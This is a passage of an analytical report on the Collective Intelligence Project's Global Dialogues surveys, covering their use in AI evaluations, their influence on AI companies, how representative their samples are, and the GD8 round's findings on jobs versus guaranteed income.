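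The tester first describes a group to the model and supplies some of the group's real answers. In CIP's example, the group is urban American women aged 18 to 25, of whom 70% find emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable. The model must then predict what percentage of the group chose each answer to another question, such as whether emotional bonds with chatbots are acceptable. Finally, the tester compares the prediction with the participants' actual answers. Suppose the model predicts a split of 50%, 30% and 20% across three options, and the real split was 40%, 30% and 30%. One simple measure of the error is half the sum of the differences, which here means the model assigned 10% of the group to the wrong answer.

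The test uses poll answers rather than the agreement rates from Remesh, which would have meant measuring one model's predictions against another's. But poll answers are imprecise for small groups. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so a round of 1,000 might include 20 American women and perhaps five who are young and urban. Each of those five moves the result that models are scored against by 20 points, so a model that accurately predicted the views of young urban American women in general could still score badly. The test makes more sense for large groups, such as all participants under 35.

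A score means little without a baseline, as with Remesh's accuracy figure. Here the baseline could be the worldwide average. CIP also publishes its data, so the answers may be in future models' training data.

Independent research supports running such a test. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared digital twins of individual people with the people themselves on 164 outcomes in 19 studies, and identified five ways the twins distort the people they represent. Predicting a group is easier than predicting a person because random errors cancel out, but errors from a model's stereotypes about the group remain.

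### Weval

CIP also runs Weval, a free platform where people without technical training can write tests for AI models. A doctor, for example, can describe cases from her clinic and list what a good answer should include. CIP's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* explains that Weval then runs the test on the most popular models. According to Weval's documentation, test writers can give important points more weight, and the platform repeats tests to see whether a model gets better or worse after an update. Another language model judges how well each answer covers the points. CIP has warned that such judges are fragile and prone to bias, so a score depends partly on the judge.

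CIP's review of 2025 describes a continuous loop in which Global Dialogues gathers the public's values and Weval turns them into tests that influence AI companies. The tests that the review describes in most detail did not start with Global Dialogues. CIP consulted about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives for a test of political bias, and derived 400 prompts and 107 criteria from what they said. In Sri Lanka, it worked with local groups to test what chatbots told voters before the 2025 local elections, and found that most models gave generic, irrelevant answers. A test of maternal health advice in three Indian languages used questions that 20 medical professionals had reviewed. CIP also gathered input from 2,200 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India for a test on free expression, which it wrote about in October 2026.

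A survey answer is too general to serve as a test. To test the preference for agents that ask permission, for example, an author could invent a user who tells an agent to move her savings to a better account, and give points if the agent states the fees and waits for her approval. But GD6 doesn't establish whether the agent should also ask before it spends three dollars on parking, so the author has to decide, and a different author could produce a stricter test from the same data. CIP has announced a framework for testing agents against Global Dialogues findings, and will have to make many such choices. The consultation on political bias avoided some of these choices by asking people about the criteria directly.

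### The Global Dialogues Challenge

In 2025, CIP invited anyone to make something from the data. Judges scored the entries on storytelling, creativity and applicability. The overall winner was Saranyan Vigraham's *AI Cultural Intelligence Agency*, a detective game in which children find out why people in different cultures hope for and fear different things from AI. CIP also gave a prize in each category:

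- **Storytelling:** Kashish Kalra's *The World Wants to Feel AI* explores how people in different cultures want to interact with AI.
- **Creativity:** Megha Goel's *If Words Were Enough* invites people to write limericks with an AI around untranslatable words, to see what it misunderstands.
- **Applicability:** Ganesh Gopalkrishna Hegde's *AI Social Contract and Atlas of AI Sentiment* maps attitudes to AI in more than 40 countries.

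The winning entries were mainly ways of communicating the results. Some honourable mentions were more technical, including a project on simulating different users' preferences.

OpenAI hosted the online event where CIP announced the winners. The three judges were Tang, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, and Nabiha Syed, who directs the Mozilla Foundation. Tyna Eloundou, also of OpenAI, moderated. In OpenAI's recording, Hitzig invites feedback on the model spec, the document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave, and Eloundou says the company is still working out how communities could pass on their local needs and norms. Neither commits OpenAI to using the data.

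### What companies did with the answers

Evidence that the answers influenced companies becomes thinner as the kind of influence becomes more important.

| Kind of involvement | Best evidence | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Attending or hosting | OpenAI hosted the Challenge event and supplied a judge | OpenAI |
| Helping to design questions | CIP developed GD6 with the Forum, to which six companies belong | CIP |
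| Using the data in tests | Meta and Cohere used findings to "stress-test assumptions and shape evaluation agendas" | CIP |
| Changing a rule or product | No known case | |

In its announcement, CIP credits the Forum as a whole with helping to develop GD6, so it is unclear whether any of the companies wrote or changed a question.

The claim about Meta and Cohere comes from CIP's review of 2025, which also lists Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes as users. CIP adds that tests on Weval influenced model tuning, safety decisions and release planning. CIP doesn't identify a model, a test or a decision, and the companies' public statements about the Forum don't confirm any of this. Banks also writes that AI labs use the data, but was writing for Prolific, CIP's supplier.

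No company is known to have changed a rule or product because of a Global Dialogues result. Meta's document on the Forum, updated in March 2026, lists what participants wanted but no changes Meta made in response, and it doesn't mention CIP or Global Dialogues. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the Forum's results underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities of security, privacy and safeguards.

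At the Challenge event, Tang described a closer case, from an early conversation between CIP, OpenAI and members of the public. One person complained that ChatGPT had promised to remember something important but forgot it by the next day. OpenAI later gave ChatGPT a memory, but Tang said that months or years passed in between and didn't claim that the complaint was the reason. The conversation also predated Global Dialogues.

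Companies seldom publish the reasons for their decisions, so the answers may have had effects that outsiders can't see. For example, a company might make its agent ask before paying because of a survey, legal advice or common sense. The companies also had commercial reasons to take part. In its first announcement, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab said that the Forum would improve "product market fit" by showing companies what users want. The Forum may still lead to something more concrete, as the lab's *Understanding AI Adoption*, the call for papers for a July 2026 symposium, promised industry-wide recommendations for building agents.

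The surveys' influence would also be more welcome if the summaries that companies read were reliable. CIP reported in its review of 2025 that 58% of participants thought AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives, but the figure in GD6 was 38%. CIP probably confused this question with the one about trust in chatbots, where the figure was 58%.

### Does a survey count as participation?

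*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) argues that surveys are a poor way to give the public a role in AI. It names CIP's work among the surveys that AI companies use on the assumption that the results capture diverse perspectives. The paper cites CIP's earlier work because it was written before CIP publicly launched Global Dialogues, but most of its argument also applies to the series.

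Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers that surveyed the public about AI. Only six had authors from the Global South, and 38 did not report testing their questions beforehand. The people who write a survey decide which concepts it uses, so Western researchers can build their own assumptions into it without noticing. Fourteen papers described their samples as representative, but used the word so inconsistently that they created an "illusion of representation". Communication also went one way, since participants answered, often for pay, but had to search for the results themselves. Surveys reach the fourth of eight rungs, consultation, on a well-known ladder of citizen participation. Tahaei and colleagues fear that companies will use consultation to justify what they already intended to do, and recommend that researchers write surveys with the people affected.

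For example, the GD5 question "Who should own a recording of a whale's song?" treats the recording as property, an idea that people in some societies might not apply to a whale. Nine in ten participants still named an owner, choosing the community that protects the animals, the person who made the recording, or the whale.

CIP can best reply that its method avoids several of these faults. Only four of the 44 papers included their data, and only one reported several rounds of a survey. CIP publishes its data and has repeated its survey since 2024, so outsiders can check and correct its claims. Participants can also use free-text answers to object to a question's framing, and other participants can support the objection. The participant who doubted that humans could respect another species when they barely tolerate each other was challenging the question's premise, and no multiple-choice option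 would have recorded that.

Participants can also use AI to write free-text answers, or copy them from the internet. Tahaei and colleagues discarded 12 of about 300 responses to a 2023 trial survey on Prolific because participants seemed to have done so. Global Dialogues also recruits through Prolific, and language models have become much better since then.

As a measure of opinion, Global Dialogues is more open to correction than most of the surveys in the review. It answers the complaint about power less well. Participants can write what they like about whales or agents, but CIP and its partners choose the topic, and companies decide whether to act on the results. CIP could use its existing software to let participants vote on the next round's topic. It could also require each partner to publish what it changed after a round, and what it decided not to change and why.

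## How representative the sample is, and the round on AI wealth (2026)

In February 2026, Evan Hadfield of CIP and Andrew Konya of Remesh, organisations behind Global Dialogues, published a measure of how closely its samples match the world's population. Although both had reason to favour the series, it rates "poor" on their scale in the most detailed comparison.

Their Global Representativeness Index (GRI) divides the world's people into groups, such as age bands. If pᵢ is a group's share of the sample and qᵢ is its share of the population, then

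GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The formula adds up the gaps for all groups, whether a group has too many people or too few. It halves the total because each misplaced participant creates two gaps, a surplus in one group and a shortage in another. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a score of 0.75 means that a quarter of the sample would have to move to a different group. Here are two invented samples of 1,000 people from an invented population:

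| Age group | Population | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 40% | 65% | 65% |
| 35 to 54 | 35% | 25% | 32% |
| 55 and over | 25% | 10% | 3% |
| **GRI** | | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **Effective sample size** | | 735 | 369 |

In sample A the gaps are 25, 10 and 15 points. They total 50, and half of that is 25, so the GRI is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Sample B's gaps are 25, 3 and 22 points, which also total 50, so its score is the same.

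From GD1 to GD7, the series averaged 0.99 on gender and 0.83 on continent, partly because Prolific fills places by region and, where it can, by sex. The average fell to 0.34 when Hadfield and Konya split the world into 2,699 groups by country, gender and age combined. No sample of 1,000 could score 1 on this test, because there are more groups than participants. Their simulations put the highest attainable score at 0.79, so the series reached about 43% of what was possible. Scores on the combined split didn't improve between GD1 (0.337) and GD7 (0.330).

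### What weighting costs

Pollsters usually correct a lopsided sample by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others'. In sample A, 100 older people represent 250, so each of their answers counts two and a half times. In sample B, 30 older people represent 250, so each answer counts more than eight times. If three of those 30 had answered differently, the result for the whole population would have moved by 2.5 percentage points, even though those three people are 0.3% of the sample.

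The design effect measures this loss of precision as the sum of qᵢ²/pᵢ over all groups, which is 1.36 for sample A and 2.71 for sample B. Dividing 1,000 by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise. Sample B's effective size is only half of sample A's, even though both have the same GRI, because shortages reduce precision far more than surpluses do. As the Collective Intelligence Project's *Methodology* explains, a surplus wastes interviews, while a shortage amplifies the noise from the few people who answered.

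For country, gender and age, the average design effect of the seven rounds is 3.04, so an average round of 1,075 people would be equivalent to a simple random sample of about 354. Hadfield and Konya give a much lower figure, 189, because they also multiply by the share of participants whose group appears in the population data. Their figure implies that this share is only about 53%, which is odd, since everyone has a country and an age. Perhaps the labels in the two datasets often failed to match. If so, 189 is too low, and 0.34 probably is too, because the formula treats unmatched participants as misplaced. Or perhaps the software used the share of the *population* that the sample covers. That would be a reasonable penalty for groups in which nobody answered, because weighting can't correct for them.

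Either way, a round is about as precise as a random sample of a few hundred people, not a thousand. The loss of precision is greatest for rural people. When Hadfield and Konya weighted by country and by urban or rural residence, the average effective sample size fell to 96.

### How other surveys compare

The World Values Survey has asked people about their beliefs since 1981. It interviews about 57,600 people per wave, chosen by random sampling within about 40 countries. The GRI website of the Collective Intelligence Project scores both surveys against the world's population:

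| Groups compared | Global Dialogues | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Continent | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Age | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Urban or rural | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Country | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Country, gender and age | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| **Effective sample size** | 189 | 5,695 |

Global Dialogues scores higher than the World Values Survey on country because it recruits from more countries and allots places roughly by population, whereas the World Values Survey interviews similar numbers of people in large and small countries. The website attributes the higher scores of Global Dialogues to its design, under the heading "Deliberate design outperforms convenience sampling", but the World Values Survey is not a convenience sample. Within the countries it covers, the World Values Survey reaches a much better mix of old and young, urban and rural people. Its effective size is also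 30 times larger, so for most purposes it's the stronger survey.

Regional surveys are scored against the population of the countries they cover, which is easier to match than the whole world's. Afrobarometer interviewed 53,444 people in 39 African countries. It scores 0.53 on country, gender and age, with an effective sample size of 16,152. By the website's estimate, Afrobarometer's average score over all comparisons would fall from 0.81 to about 0.35 if CIP scored it against the world's population.

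### Unusual people in the right groups

A sample with a perfect GRI could still be untrustworthy. If the only 60-year-old woman from Kenya in a round is a software developer who answers surveys for pay, she fits the right demographic category, but CIP may learn little from her about other Kenyan women her age. Hadfield and Konya acknowledge this limit.

The team behind AIMS, an American survey on the moral standing of AI, tested how much the source of a sample matters by putting the same questions to 1,510 Americans from Prolific and 1,099 from Ipsos and similar panels in late 2024. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* reports that the Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex, but 64% of it had talked with a robot or an AI, compared with 29% of the other sample. The Prolific participants were also less worried about AI, and 57% of them supported a ban on developing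 sentient AI, compared with 66% of the others. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI explained little of the gap in most attitudes.

The comparison sample also came from online panels, so its figures may also be inaccurate. But it matched the census on more characteristics, and the direction of the difference fits the 2025 rounds, in which participants used AI far more than the general public. Since the known differences don't explain the gap, CIP couldn't remove it by weighting for AI use. The problem may be worse in poorer countries, where people with a computer and an account on a paid-survey website differ more from their neighbours than such people do in the United States.

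### Jobs or income (GD8)

CIP planned GD8 with the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that works on how to share the wealth AI may create. By then, OpenAI had proposed a public fund that would give Americans a stake in AI companies, and Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress, had proposed an "AI dividend" for workers who lose their jobs. The two nonprofits surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries, according to CIP's *Built on Shared Knowledge*.

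In the question that drew the most attention, participants imagined that AI handles most tasks and chose between a society where everyone has a guaranteed job, with shorter hours and better conditions, and one where everyone has a guaranteed income and work is no longer central. *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (Perrigo, 2026), written for TIME, reported that 52% chose guaranteed jobs, 39% chose guaranteed income, and 9% had no preference.

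The margin of error depends on how many people the sample is really worth. For a lead of 13 points it is 1.96 × √((0.52 + 0.39 − 0.13²) / n), where n is the sample size:

| Sample size used | 95% margin on the 13-point lead |
|---|---|
| 1,041 (if the sample were random) | about 6 points |
| 354 (average after weighting) | about 10 points |
| 189 (Hadfield and Konya's average) | about 13 points |

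With a random sample of 1,041 people, jobs would be clearly ahead. With an effective sample size of 189, the margin of error is slightly larger than the lead, so the two options could be tied. This is only an illustration, because it uses the average effective size from earlier rounds. That figure is probably close, though, because CIP's website gives the same average with GD8 included.

The calculation also applies to weighted results, and CIP's article doesn't mention any weighting. If 52% and 39% are raw shares, chance affects them less, but they overrepresent young people. That may understate support for jobs, because in the written answers, participants aged 56 to 65 were among the most likely to agree that people without work would sink into idleness.

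Other polls are a better reason to believe the result. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes American polling in which people preferred a jobs guarantee to a universal basic income as a response to job loss. This polling matters because GD8's result was closest in North America, at 47.2% for jobs and 40.8% for income. If CIP allotted places by population, that gap is three to five people.

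It is less certain what people rejected. The headline on Perrigo's article equates the second society with universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to every citizen. But people who receive a basic income can keep their jobs, and many supporters hope they will. In the question, the income came in a world where work had lost its place in society, and the jobs were more attractive than most real ones. A fairer test would offer the same income with and without a guaranteed job.

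CIP concludes from the written answers that people want work for identity, purpose and company. The statement "Because working is part of my purpose in life" had 60% agreement, and a typical argument for income, that people could do meaningful things without working to survive, had 62%. CIP doesn't say whether everyone voted on both statements or only on those from the side they had chosen. If everyone voted on both, the arguments for income were at least as popular as the arguments for jobs, and many people accepted both.

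Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved, offers another explanation. She told Perrigo that people are more confident of getting ahead through work than of receiving a good and stable income from the AI economy. Someone who fears that a government would cut the payments might choose jobs over them even without finding work meaningful. Only 26.6% of participants called their current job good by their own definition, so they weren't defending the jobs they have, though 66.8% thought their job made a meaningful contribution. While 40% expected AI to automate their job within ten years, only 21% thought it should.

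### Small segments

CIP finds the sharpest disagreement in the reasons people gave. The claim that a guaranteed income would "breed laziness, corruption, and decadence" had 75% agreement in Indonesia and 10% among Buddhists. Four similar statements had 10% to 19% agreement among Buddhists and 74% to 79% in Western Asia or among people aged 56 to 65.

CIP doesn't give the number of Buddhists in the sample. They make up about 7% of the world's population, which would mean roughly 70 participants. If that group lost precision at the same rate as a whole round, it would be only as precise as a random sample of about 13 people, and a share near one half would have a margin of error of about 27 points. Sampling error alone still couldn't explain a gap of 65 points. The agreement rates are a bigger source of doubt because they consist mostly of predicted votes. Remesh's model predicts similar votes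 on similar statements, so one error about Buddhists would appear in all of them, and similar results across those statements add little evidence. Most Buddhists also live in a handful of Asian countries, so even a real difference may be due to nationality rather than religion.

### Why share the gains?

Participants also chose the best reason for sharing the wealth from AI. The most common choice, at 46%, was that developers built AI on shared human knowledge. Another 32% chose compensation for lost jobs, and 13% chose payment for personal data that companies used without consent. The 14-point lead is slightly more secure than the one for jobs, since its margin of error with 189 respondents is about 12 points.

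CIP infers that people want a share as a return on a common inheritance, "not as compensation for harm". But the second and third reasons are both forms of compensation, and together they had 45%, nearly the same share as the first. The options also overlap, since a novelist whose books a company used for training could choose either shared knowledge or unpaid data and mean the same thing. CIP adds that the order was reversed in Europe, where lost jobs led by 41% to 39%, but a proportional sample would include only about 90 Europeans, which makes that a difference of about two people.

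Other answers support CIP's reading better, because most participants put need ahead of damage done by AI even when the question stated what they would be giving up. When they had to choose which regions a fund should serve first, 64% chose the poorest, even if AI had not caused the poverty. And 65% would accept slower distribution in order to start where need is greatest.

### Services or cash?

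Answers to two questions about sharing wealth from AI seem to contradict each other. The first question asked what participants would want for their community if AI automates many jobs; 57% chose free public services, such as healthcare and housing, and only 10% chose cash. The second asked how a global AI fund should deliver resources; 67% chose direct cash payments to people, and 9% chose government grants or better public services. At least 24% of participants must have chosen services in the first question and cash in the second.

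CIP suspects that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to provide them, and there is some evidence for this in GD8. In that round, 56% distrusted their government and 27% trusted it, and the most common worry about an AI fund was corruption in handing out the money (48.7%). Only 11% wanted governments to appoint the fund's council, while 48% wanted members chosen for expertise and 34% wanted them elected.

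But distrust can't explain the whole difference. Even if all 9% who chose grants or services trusted their government, they would make up only a third of the 27% who do. So at least two thirds of the people who trust their government also chose something else, usually cash or another option that bypasses the state.

The two questions differ in ways that could produce the same result without any distrust. The first is about what a community should have, and the second is about how a distant organisation should deliver help. A global fund can send money to a phone much more easily than it can run a hospital in Peru, so someone could sensibly want a free local clinic but prefer that the fund send cash. The second question also mentions government, while the first uses the phrase "free public services".

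CIP could check its explanation by comparing, in its existing data, people who trust their government with people who don't. If distrust is the reason, those who trust their government should choose services from the fund much more often. In a later round, CIP could offer half the participants services run by the government and the other half services run by an independent body. Participants trust public research institutions (70%) far more than governments, so if CIP is right, they should choose the independent body's services more often.

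### Who took part in GD8?

It is unclear how many people's answers CIP counted in GD8. Its article gives 1,041 people in 64 countries, its GRI website lists 904, and Simpson, in a paper that dates the survey to February 2026, gives 1,023 people in 62 countries. According to Collective Intelligence Project's *Python Library*, the software that computes the representativeness scores uses each person's country, age group, religion, urban or rural residence and gender, which it records only as male or female. CIP may have left out the 137 people missing from the website's count because they lacked a usable answer to one of these questions. But the same software counted nearly everyone in earlier rounds, so this would not explain why GD8 lost so many. With 904 people, GD8 scored 0.296 on country, gender and age, lower than any of the first seven rounds.

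CIP has since held GD9, but the GRI website doesn't list it.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) describes its participants differently in different places. On its page for the 2025 Index, it says it questions "a representative sample of the globe" every other month, and on its blog it told a reader that the sample was "stratified representative". It is more careful at the end of its GD8 article, where it says the survey is "not a nationally representative opinion poll" and that participants were mostly urban and used to digital technology. By its count, 67% of them were under 35, while well under half of the world's adults are that young.

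Simpson treats GD8 as evidence of what the general population wants and contrasts it with Anthropic's study of 81,000 people, which he takes to represent active AI users. But 98% of GD8's participants encountered AI at least weekly, and more than half used it daily. CIP reports that 80% of participants in sub-Saharan Africa expect the benefits of AI to reach their region. It suggests this is because the region has often skipped older systems and gone straight to new technology, but a simpler explanation is that these participants already earn money online.
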